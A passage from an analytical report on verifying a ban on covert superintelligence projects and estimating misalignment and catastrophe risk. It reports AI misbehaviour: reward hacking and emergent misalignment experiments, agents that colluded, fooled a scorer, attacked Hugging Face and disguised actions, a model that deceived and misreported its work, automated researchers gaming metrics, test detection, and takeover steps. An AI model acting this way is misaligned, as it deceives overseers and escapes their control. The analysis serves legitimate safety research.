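The proposals differ on how interviews should be conducted. The draft agreement would have American and Chinese officials conduct them and let the researcher's home state oversee them to prevent misconduct. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for neutral locations and guarantees of safety. An official from home might protect a researcher from foreign pressure, but few people would reveal a secret state project in front of one. Interviews are therefore more likely to expose a company or academic group whose government wants the truth than a project run by the government itself.

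### Inspections at short notice

Research is difficult without records of what worked and what failed, so a search of offices and computers may find evidence even where there are few chips. Scher suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge the host country has accepted in advance. This would make it harder for a government to protect its own offenders and for foreign inspectors to abuse their powers.

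Under the draft agreement, a member that has credible information about a suspected site can also request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agrees by consensus, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the requesting country must approve the inspection team. Each country can face at most 20 of these inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

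At that rate, inspectors could confirm strong suspicions but not search a whole country. Following up the 1,000 false leads in the earlier satellite example would take them 50 years. Domestic police could check most of the addresses much faster, but only an honest government would let them do it properly. The 24 hours' notice also leaves little time to remove a large cluster but plenty to delete files.

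The Chemical Weapons Convention is the model for this procedure. It lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member's territory, which that member cannot refuse. No member has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Even the United States, which repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the first five years, never did so. International bodies confirmed chemical attacks in Syria through separate investigations set up for that purpose.

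The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some violations but, judging by the record, governments are reluctant to request one even when they think someone is cheating. Inspections would be harder to obtain under the draft AI agreement than under the convention, because the United States and China could each veto one. The procedure is therefore most useful against companies and small groups, or in countries outside the council, once an informant or intelligence agency has identified a site.

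### Checking code and training at declared developers

An established developer is easier to check because inspectors know where it is and can make monitoring a condition of staying in business. Scher puts automated code review first. An AI system would screen the developer's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only what bears on compliance, such as a program containing a new training algorithm. Inspectors could investigate what it reports without reading everything else. This would be a good way to catch a company that let permitted research drift into banned research.

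But inspectors would need to know that the developer had submitted everything, and that the reviewing system was competent, hard to trick and not sabotaging the check. Code review also misses work on computers the developer hasn't declared. Resident auditors could notice some of what code review misses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

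Scher's cheaper measures include written statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no banned work is under way. He thinks these would be ineffective against a highly competent violator. Verifiers could also test the developer's AI models. If a ban is working, the models should stop improving, so an unexplained gain would be a reason to investigate. It would not prove a violation, because nobody can predict precisely how a change in training affects a model's abilities, and newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

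A review of training on monitored chips could also catch violators who don't work for a declared developer. A small group that invented a better method on a hidden cluster would probably need a large, monitored cluster to train a powerful model with that method. Inspectors there could compare the training code with methods known before the ban. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done banned research. This check could stop academics and developers who have no large cluster of their own, but not a state that trains on hidden chips.

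Stopping people from using existing models for banned research is harder. Automated classifiers could screen users' requests and the model's outputs, but users might disguise their requests. Running a model takes few chips, so Scher thinks the screening would inspire confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

### What Article IX would require

Article IX of the draft agreement would make each member responsible for researchers on its territory. A domestic agency would keep in contact with people working near the boundary of banned research and explain where that boundary lies. It would also impose penalties proportionate to the offence but severe enough to deter.

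The agency would have to provide a secure way to report unintended discoveries. A researcher working on a permitted medical system, for example, might accidentally discover a method that makes training any AI system much cheaper. Without a safe way to report it, the researcher might publish the method, or hide it for fear of punishment. Scher and colleagues suggest adapting American procedures for containing leaks of classified information.

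This arrangement creates another risk, which is that a discovery too dangerous to publish would reach the two governments most able to exploit it. The domestic agency must share each report with the Technical Body's Research Controls division, and Article X requires the Technical Body to pass all its information to the United States and China.

At the international level, Article IX provides for interviews, checks on researchers' employment, and auditors in selected organisations. Scher and colleagues want incentives as well as penalties, since a ban would put many experts out of work. They cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

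### Estimating how soon an insider would talk

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model to test whether large conspiracies could stay secret. It assumes that *N* people know the secret and that each has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them exposes it in a year is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treats φ as a constant yearly rate, so the chance of exposure within *t* years is *L* = 1 − e^(−φ × *t*).

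Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders revealed, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time each came out. The US National Security Agency's surveillance programme PRISM lasted 6 years, and he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about it. For the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, he counted 6,700 people and 25 years. Both cases give a *p* of about 4 in a million. For misleading forensic work at the FBI, he counted 500 people and 6 years, which gives 245 in a million.

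Grimes uses the lowest value, 4.09 in a million, to favour the conspirators. With 1,257 people, φ is about 0.0051. Over ten years the exponent is 0.051, so the chance of exposure, *L*, is 5 per cent. With the FBI value, the same group's chance would be 93 per cent.

In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), a reader called nmrqip pointed out that the formula fails when the number of people changes. Grimes accepted this and published a correction, which adds up the yearly rates over the life of the secret. The results for groups of constant size did not change. Another reader objected that three cases can't establish a general value of *p*, especially when the value from one is more than 50 times the values from the others. The journal's editor replied that no estimates had existed before.

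Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes more fundamental criticisms. Grimes could study only secrets that came out, and no one knows how many never did, so his *p* may be too high. But he also counted the staff of whole institutions when far fewer people knew the secret, which makes *p* too low. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, *p* would be 100 times higher. Hagen also argues that the Tuskegee study was unethical from its start in 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years. This lowers *p* for Tuskegee from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million, a small change compared with the differences in *p* between cases.

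Hagen's other main objection is that a leak may not lead to exposure. Several people had revealed parts of the NSA's surveillance before Edward Snowden provided documents in 2013, but few paid attention. A verifier whose job was to investigate such reports would probably do better than the press, though a claim without evidence might still fail to persuade a divided council.

The Soviet biological programme offers a rough check on the model. Biopreparat had 25,000 employees, and an insider defected after 17 years. If *N* includes every employee, the lower *p* gives an 81 per cent chance of exposure in that time. At one institute, only 30 of 4,200 staff were cleared to know the programme's purpose. If the share was the same everywhere, about 180 people knew, and the higher *p*, the FBI value, gives a 52 per cent chance. Both results fit what happened, which suggests using the higher *p* when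 *N* includes only people who know the secret.

### When AI systems replace most of the staff

The table applies Grimes's formula to covert AI projects that last eight years.

| People who know | Yearly rate φ, lowest to highest *p* | Chance of exposure within eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02 to 0.7 | 15 to over 99 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.004 to 0.2 | 3 to 82 per cent |
| 50 | 0.0002 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 9 per cent |

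Suppose a project employs 1,000 people for two years and then replaces 950 of them with AI systems. At the highest *p*, Grimes's corrected formula gives a 40 per cent chance of exposure over eight years if the people who leave pose no further risk of exposure. His original formula would have given 9 per cent, because it left out the two years when the staff was large. But former employees still know the secret, and some may resent losing their jobs. If they are as likely to talk as before, the chance remains 82 per cent.

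A project that began with 50 people and capable AI systems would benefit much more, because the other 950 people would never learn about it. It might also finish sooner. If it took four years, its chance of exposure would be only 5 per cent at the highest *p*. Scher reaches a similar conclusion without the model. He argues that once AI systems can do the research, a violator needs only computing capacity, and hidden data centres become the hardest problem for verifiers.

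An assessor could use a rate *f* of 0.03 to 0.2 a year for finding a covert state project through insiders, if about 1,000 people know its purpose. The lower end allows for secrets that never came out and for tight state control. Offering insiders rewards and asylum could raise the rate. For a project with 50 such people, the same assumptions give about 0.0015 to 0.01 a year. These figures are judgements based on a handful of cases. An assessor can add these rates to those for physical searches if the two routes are independent.

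### Privacy, academic freedom and political abuse

Many of these measures would be intrusive even for researchers who had done nothing wrong. Scher's list includes monitoring software on work devices and secure offices where staff can't bring their phones. The version of *Article IX* on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book would have authorities monitor researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". The November 2025 draft covers only employment. That reduction is sensible because a record of where someone works is much less invasive than a record of where they go, and it would still let authorities notice when an expert disappeared.

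Academic freedom would also suffer. The draft forbids members to assist banned research by teaching or publishing it, and Scher's catalogue includes official review of controlled research before publication. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it. Whether this is constitutional remains unresolved, as the government dropped its case against the *Progressive* in 1979 before the Supreme Court could rule. AI researchers share code publicly far more than weapons scientists do, so a review would disrupt more of their ordinary work.

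Scher warns that governments could misuse the measures to repress political opposition, suppress legitimate research or extend surveillance. A government might accuse a critic of banned research to get access to the critic's files, or send inspectors to a foreign company to learn its trade secrets. Even well-meaning officials could block harmless work by defining banned research poorly.

The proposed safeguards work best against the theft of secrets. Automated reviews would refer only suspicious items to a human, and inspectors could share only information relevant to the agreement. IAEA staff already face criminal penalties for leaks. Researchers could ask the Research Controls division to clarify or change the boundary of banned research, which would help with honest mistakes.

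Researchers would have less protection from their own governments. The domestic agency would know who worked on what and could punish them, and home-state oversight of interviews would not protect them if the home state itself abused its power. Even if an international judge refused an improper international warrant, a government could still use its own police. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk, which is another reason to set them up first.

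Monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people. If AI systems did most research, verifiers could concentrate on monitoring those systems on declared chips and leave most researchers alone. But undeclared chips would also become more dangerous, and governments might respond by searching more homes and offices.

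## Judging whether the result would be misaligned and catastrophic

If nobody stops a covert project in time, the danger depends on what it has built and how well the rest of the world can cope. The harm probability *q* covers both, and an assessor can write it as *m* × *c*, where *m* is the chance that the finished system is misaligned and *c* is the chance that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe.

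Both numbers need strict definitions. Every AI system sometimes does things its developers didn't intend, so a loose definition would put *m* close to 1 and make it useless. Here *m* counts only systems that pursue an unintended goal persistently enough to resist correction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths and severe disruption of the world's social and political order as examples of catastrophe. An assessor who counted only human extinction would get a lower *c*.

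People often object that a small covert project would build only a weak system. That is a good reason to lengthen the completion time *T*, which runs until the project has a dangerous system, but an assessor who has done so can't use the same reason again to lower *q*.

### How training produces unintended goals

Developers train a modern AI system by choosing a way to score its behaviour, not by writing a goal into it. Training adjusts the system's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can edit the weights to install a chosen goal, or be certain how the system will act in situations unlike its training.

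Scoring can reward behavior the developer didn't intend, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a developer rewards a system for writing programs that pass automatic tests. The system can earn the reward by writing correct programs or by tampering with the tests, and training will strengthen the tampering if nobody notices it.

Even if training scores behaviour accurately, the resulting system may be misaligned. A system that aims to help its users and one that aims for a high score will behave alike as long as helping scores well. The difference may appear only when the system gets an opportunity it never had in training. Tests before release can miss it, especially if the system recognises that it is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists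 the ability to recognise tests among the behaviours that now make safety testing difficult in practice.

The case for extreme danger also relies on a claim called instrumental convergence. Money, computing capacity and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system would tend to seek them and to avoid being switched off. Chin observes that people who make this argument usually present a takeover as the default outcome without describing the physical steps. The argument is most convincing for a system that plans well and pursues one goal consistently. It is less clear how far it applies to systems trained on human writing and approval, which may end up with a mixture of weaker aims.

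### What secrecy does to safety work

A covert project has less time for caution than a legal developer. If verifiers would discover it at a combined rate of 0.3 a year, six more months of safety testing would give them a 14 per cent chance of finding it in that time. The project may lose everything if it is found, whereas a legal developer that delays a release loses some sales.

A rogue project would also have fewer safety specialists. Any recruit could become an informant, so the project might limit itself to 50 people, and it would probably recruit mostly people who can make the system more capable. Teams of AI agents could fill some of the gaps, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that such teams produced solutions that were more effective and less aligned than those of single agents.

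Testing also takes chips. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, warn that some failures may appear only when a system works for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them. A project short of chips would have to divert some from its main research to do these runs.

Nobody outside a covert project would check its work. OpenAI says its precautions for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, included stricter isolation, monitoring of all the model's actions and written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. A covert project could copy all of these, but no auditor would notice if it skipped one. Casper and Mindermann think existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to use them, but a covert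 project would be accountable only to the people who ordered it.

A covert project couldn't report its failures either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has recorded 44 cases in which AI companies' agents did things their users hadn't wanted, escaped from a test or fabricated their results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The project's staff could read about such incidents, but they couldn't ask outside specialists about a new kind of failure. A ban would also leave them fewer relevant published failures to learn from, because legal developers would train fewer new models.

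Because of the unilateralist's curse, the group that goes ahead is also likely to underestimate the danger and do little to guard against it.

These are all reasons to expect a higher *m* than for a legal developer with the same technology. Nobody has measured how much higher.

### Why the system might still obey

A violator has a strong interest in building an AI that obeys it. A government that risked sanctions or war to build a superintelligence would gain nothing from one it couldn't command, and its leaders would be among the first people in danger. That should lead them to fund at least some safety work, unless they believed a rival was about to finish first. But they could still fail, as legal developers who want obedient systems sometimes do.

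The violator could also use methods that other people have published. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026), for example, introduced a free tool that automatically retrains language models to reduce safety failures, such as telling users what they want to hear. If a ban left alignment research legal, more such methods would be published, and a project that finished in the fifteenth year of the ban would have better ones than a project that finished in the second. This could lower *m* considerably over the course of the ban, if methods developed on the weaker, legal models also worked on a much stronger one.

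### Experiments on narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues tested whether a narrow flaw in training could have broad effects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't disclose it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including some that recommended harmful acts or said that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so it depended on the apparent bad faith of the examples and not on the code alone.

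A later experiment, reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), was closer to ordinary development. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks of the kind the company uses. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved elsewhere, and it tried to sabotage code from a safety research project in 12 per cent of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour.

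Both experiments suggest that careless data or a badly designed test in a covert project could spoil a system's behaviour well beyond the task concerned. A hurried team is more likely to make such mistakes. But the researchers deliberately created the conditions for failure in both experiments, so the percentages aren't estimates of *m*. OpenAI researchers also found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse most of the damage in models like those of Betley and colleagues. A covert team could easily do the same if it noticed the problem.

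### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence from outside such experiments. OpenAI was running a security benchmark in which tens of thousands of AI agents had to break into practice software, each through one specified weakness. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets could not be broken into that way. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

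OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They worked together on ways to fool the program that scored their results. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning shows they recognised this was outside their task. In at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents disguised actions, though only in small trials of the technique.

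The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the answers they needed, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single OpenAI research model. OpenAI is a leading developer with a large safety staff and had apparently not built the model to misbehave, yet the model knowingly went far beyond its instructions. A covert project that used similar training methods would have no reason to expect a better result.

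The incident is weaker evidence of lasting hostile goals. The agents were trying to pass a test, and in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, they falsified records to deceive the scoring program, not people. The impossible tasks encouraged cheating, and most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the exchange. The terms of the investigation also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances, both of which matter a great deal for *m*. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and warn that some errors probably remain.

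### The model that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorised task without checking back. It had also become better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits.

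GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly more deceptive than its predecessor, which is evidence that alignment doesn't automatically improve with capability, even from one version of a model to the next. We can't tell much from this about how bad the problem was. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* mentions worse results on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper could not identify, and OpenAI hasn't yet explained the cause.

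OpenAI noticed the decline because it tested the model and had an earlier version to compare it with. A covert project could do the same. But it is more doubtful that the project would then stop, because its leaders would have broken the law and spent years to get that far, and they would have no customers or regulators to worry about.

### Ten failures that automated researchers reduced

The best recent evidence for a low *m* is the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It tested whether AI agents could correct ten known alignment failures, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking, in small open models. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes on one H200, a successor to the H100 chip.

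Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, would close half the gap. They rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, and hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The best methods reduced all ten failures, improved scores on the hidden benchmarks, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

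Twenty-eight human safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20 per cent. The agents had an advantage, because only they could revise their methods after each test.

A second experiment is more relevant to a project building something new. Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a simulated behavioural audit to 65 per cent in about 60 hours, using 2,400 training examples. The released version, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent.

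If results like these hold up, a shortage of safety specialists would matter much less, and even a violator with 16 chips would have enough computing power. The violator would still need an AI model capable of doing the research. Claude runs on monitored commercial services, so a careful violator would probably use a downloaded or stolen model.

The study can't show that a covert superintelligence would be safe. The agents corrected failures that people already knew how to measure, but the main fear is that an AI will have a goal that tests don't reveal. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would last through long further training on other tasks, which a project seeking more capability would do next. The automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. Monitoring caught these attempts,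 but a more capable or more determined agent might evade it.

The evidence suggests a high chance that a hurried project's system would show some misaligned behaviour, but it does not show whether that behaviour would amount to a persistent goal that resists correction. A central value of 0.6 for *m* seems reasonable, with a range from 0.3 to 0.95.

### From a misaligned system to catastrophe

Chin models two ways in which people could lose control of AI. In the gradual one, businesses and governments hand over more and more work to AI until people can no longer support themselves or influence events. This requires AI to be in use throughout the economy, so a single hidden system is unlikely to cause it. In the sudden one, a superintelligent system carries out a plan that people can't stop. Chin's example comes from a fictional scenario in which the system makes biological weapons and drones,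 and he concedes that some readers will find the details unrealistic.

For a covert project, the sudden route would involve roughly these steps.

| Step | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| The system hides its goal, or its operators ignore the signs | Safety tests, monitoring of its reasoning |
| It gains access to the outside world | An isolated network, a decision not to use it |
| It obtains money, chips or human helpers | Chip monitoring, banks, police |
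| It acquires the means to kill or overpower people on a vast scale | Controls on dangerous materials, military and medical defences |
| Others fail to stop it in time | Early warning, defenders' AI |

If each step had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, *c* would be 0.8^5, or 33 per cent. At 95 per cent a step it would be 77 per cent, and at 50 per cent only 3 per cent. An assessor should be wary of the low result because the steps aren't independent. A system clever enough to deceive its operators and escape is more likely to manage the rest. There may also be other routes. For example, a government might put the system in charge of its armed forces, which would remove several obstacles.

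### Whether others could contain it

Defenders would have far more chips. The covert project in *AI 2040* has 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with 200 million. If each copy of its system needed 16 chips, it could run about 31,000 copies, while the defenders could run millions of copies of legal models. Having more copies helps with work that can be divided up, such as finding and fixing weaknesses in software, but it helps much less against a plan that none of the defenders' models can foresee.

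A ban would widen this difference in quality, because it would freeze the defenders' models while the violator's improved. Without a ban, the first misaligned superintelligence might face others nearly as capable, although some of those might also be misaligned. An assessor therefore can't take reassurance about *c* from an argument that assumes everyone keeps developing AI.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that investment in defensive technology would be enough, particularly against biological weapons. Better vaccines and air filtration would reduce the damage from an attack, but a country might need years to provide them, and the attacker could strike before then.

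A shortage of chips would slow a misaligned system as well as its builders. Under a ban with strict monitoring, the system would struggle to take over a large cluster unnoticed. But a few copies on scattered small machines could survive a raid on the original site and keep working while they looked for more computing capacity. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used a rented computing environment that belonged to another company's customer, which is a modest precedent for AI agents using other people's machines.

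The same incident shows how early warning can help when developers and victims are able to act on it. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the main attack began. OpenAI later paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. But the agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and according to OpenAI, they compromised more of OpenAI's systems after Hugging Face shut them out. One investigator, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and suggested that it might be the last one.

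Most warning signs in a covert project would stay inside it. Its leaders might correct a problem quietly, but they couldn't alert anyone else without exposing themselves. Soviet officials lied about the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk for the same reason. Outsiders would probably learn of the danger only when the system acted outside the project. A less capable system might act clumsily and give them time to respond, but one that could judge its chances well would have reason to wait until it was likely to succeed.

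### Who expects catastrophe and who doubts it

Barnett and Scher think that if anyone builds superintelligence soon, humans will by default lose control, which would probably lead to extinction. They argue that nobody can reliably give such a system a chosen goal, and that a system better than people at everything strategically important would win any conflict with them. On this view, *m* and *c* are both close to 1, and secrecy hardly matters because an open project would fail too.

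Others doubt one or both steps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes two groups of doubters. One expects AI to fall short of the hype. Rapid progress in 2025 and 2026 has weakened this position, which in any case supports a longer *T*, not a lower *q*. The other group sees AI as a powerful but normal technology, comparable to electricity, that spreads slowly through institutions and remains manageable. Its members can accept that a system might be misaligned and still expect a low *c*, because turning intelligence into power requires factories, supply chains and human cooperation, all of which take time and attract attention.

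The disagreement is partly about how far intelligence can replace those things. Computer attacks and persuasion need little equipment, so a superintelligence might progress quickly in both. Building weapons or taking control of territory would be slower, unless it could get people to do the work. Results from current models can't settle the disagreement, because it concerns much more capable systems.

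Published estimates fall between the two positions. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks, 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and most put the chance lower. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, gave a figure of 20 per cent that year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent.

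None of these figures is an estimate of *q*, because they mostly assume development by legal companies, and some include misuse and war. An assessor could start with 10 per cent, cut it by a quarter to exclude other causes, and then triple the odds to allow for haste and secrecy, which gives about 20 per cent. The adjustments are guesses, but writing them down lets other people change them.

### Counting deliberate misuse separately

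A covert project could also cause a catastrophe with a system that obeyed it perfectly. A government might use such a system to disarm its rivals and rule permanently, or a sect might use it to make a weapon. Barnett and Scher list misuse, war and lasting authoritarian rule separately from loss of control, and Chin uses intent as a basic way to distinguish risks. The definition of *q* excludes this deliberate harm.

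To include misuse, an assessor also needs *u*, the chance that a violator with an obedient system would use it to cause a catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe from a finished project is then *m* × *c* + (1 − *m*) × *u*. If *m* is 0.6, *c* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.2, the total is 38 per cent, with 30 points from misalignment and 8 from misuse.

Misalignment and misuse need separate estimates because better alignment methods reduce the first and increase the second. If published methods halved *m* to 0.3, the contribution from misalignment would fall to 15 per cent, but misuse would rise to 14 per cent, because more violators would have a system that did what they wanted. The total would fall only from 38 to 29 per cent. For a group like Aum Shinrikyo, with *u* close to 1, better alignment would make the outcome worse.

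Some cases involve both misuse and misalignment. A government might order its system to attack a rival's computers, and the system might go on to attack everyone's. A workable rule is to count a catastrophe as misuse if it would have happened even if the system had done only what its operators intended, and as misalignment otherwise. By this rule the Hugging Face attack was misalignment, although the agents' original task was to break into software.

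### Stating a range for *q*

An assessor should publish *m* and *c* separately, because two people can agree on *q* for different reasons and would then disagree about what evidence should change it. The table gives three sets of values for a covert state project that finishes a dangerous system under a ban.

| Position | *m* | *c* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is manageable | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
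| Central judgement | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Catastrophe is the default | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

The low estimate of *m* assumes that automated alignment research works on much stronger systems and that the violator uses it. The central estimate of *c* reflects the defenders' large advantage in chips, their older models and the likelihood that warnings would stay secret. These estimates change only slightly for other violators. An established developer has more experience with safety work than a new state project, which might lower *m* to 0.5, while a small group might have an *m* of 0.7 but a slightly lower *c* because its system would have fewer chips. These changes leave *q* between about 0.25 and 0.3, so the choice of violator affects *q* much less than it affects *T*.

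The range of 0.03 to 0.9 describes a disagreement between people, not a statistical margin of error. An assessor who needs one number can take a weighted average of the rows. Weights of 40 per cent each for the first two rows and 20 per cent for the third give a *q* of 0.31, more than half of which comes from the third row. Halving the third row's weight to 10 per cent, and splitting the difference equally between the other two, would lower *q* to 0.24.

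Future evidence could change individual entries. *m* should fall if alignment fixes survived long further training in large models, and rise if hidden goals turned up in models that had passed every test. If defenders found and removed every copy of an escaped system, that would be a reason to lower *c*, though a weaker one for far more capable systems.

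## Preventing a restart and stopping one that is found

A ban has largely failed once a project has built a dangerous system, so the institutions enforcing the ban have to act earlier. They can lower the attempt rate *a* before a project starts, and lengthen the completion time *T* while it runs by keeping chips, models and methods out of its reach. The stopping probability *s* depends mostly on whether governments have agreed beforehand who judges a suspected violation and who acts on it.

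### Penalties and other jobs

A law that punished only the person running a banned experiment would miss many of the others the project needs. The draft agreement of November 2025 also forbids members to fund, host or supervise banned research, or to supply tools and chips for it. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part of the project on its own territory.

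American nuclear law has punished unauthorised disclosure with fines and prison since 1946. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might go further and treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. But they expect simpler measures, starting with controls on funding and publication, to have a large effect because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

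Criminal penalties lower *a* among companies and private groups. They also lengthen *T* for anyone who goes ahead, by making recruits harder to find. But when penalties are severe, a member who regrets joining a project has to confess to a serious crime in order to report it. Competition authorities address the same problem in price-fixing cartels by offering leniency to the first company that confesses. A similar offer to researchers would give every member of a secret group a reason to worry that another will confess first.

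Paid legitimate work lowers *a* by making a violation less attractive. The main precedent is the International Science and Technology Center of 1994, which grew out of an American programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many weapons scientists lost most of their income, and Western governments feared these scientists would sell their skills abroad. The centre funded civilian projects for them and connected them with foreign colleagues. A sister centre did the same in Ukraine. A 1992 American law also offered visas to up to 750 scientists from the former Soviet Union.

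Nobody knows how many of these scientists would otherwise have worked for another weapons programme, so the precedent shows that such a scheme is practical but not how far it would lower *a*. A similar scheme for AI would be affordable, since paying $500,000 a year to each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies would cost $2.5 billion a year. But many of them are already wealthy and would miss the work more than the salary. Research posts in medical AI, or on the safety of existing models, would probably do more to keep them out of banned research than payments to stay idle.

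### Moving chips into monitored sites

The draft gives members 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, bring it into a declared facility and file a register of locations, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner could not divert working chips by reporting them as scrap.

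Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version, in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would register within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 within the next 30 days. Staging would give inspectors less to do at once, but it would also give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

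For a private violator, consolidation lengthens *T*, because the project has to rely on whatever chips it can gather outside the monitored sites. It also raises *s*, since the authorities know which building to disconnect.

A government that controls the territory, by contrast, could expel the inspectors and start training on chips that the agreement had gathered in one place. At the speed assumed earlier, a million H100s would complete a run of 10^28 FLOP in about 290 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If members destroyed their chips and chip factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. This lowers *T*, so the draft needs a higher *s* to compensate, and it relies on early detection and a firm response to stop a breakout.

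Technical limits could recover part of the loss. Training needs much faster connections between chips than serving users does, so inspectors could require slow cables. Each great power could also install switches that permanently disable the other's chips. Scher and colleagues think secure controls built into chips are two to five years away, and that fitting them to existing hardware would take another one to two years. Until then, if states lose confidence in the monitoring, Barnett's last resort is to power off the chips while a rival's inspectors watch. That would be reassuring, but it would also end the AI services that are still legal and that make the ban tolerable.

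### Limiting new chips and protecting models

Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally trade chips with one another, but selling manufacturing equipment, even to another member, would need the Executive Council's unanimous approval. The rule for equipment is stricter because chips last only a few years, while a factory can produce them for much longer, and a state might join the agreement, build up an industry and then leave. The council could also cap the number of chips made each year.

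These controls lengthen *T* because a covert project can't replace its hardware as it fails. Suppose a state hides 500,000 chips and 15 per cent of those still working fail each year. After eight years, about 136,000 would still work. The failure rate is illustrative, and a careful owner might lose fewer.

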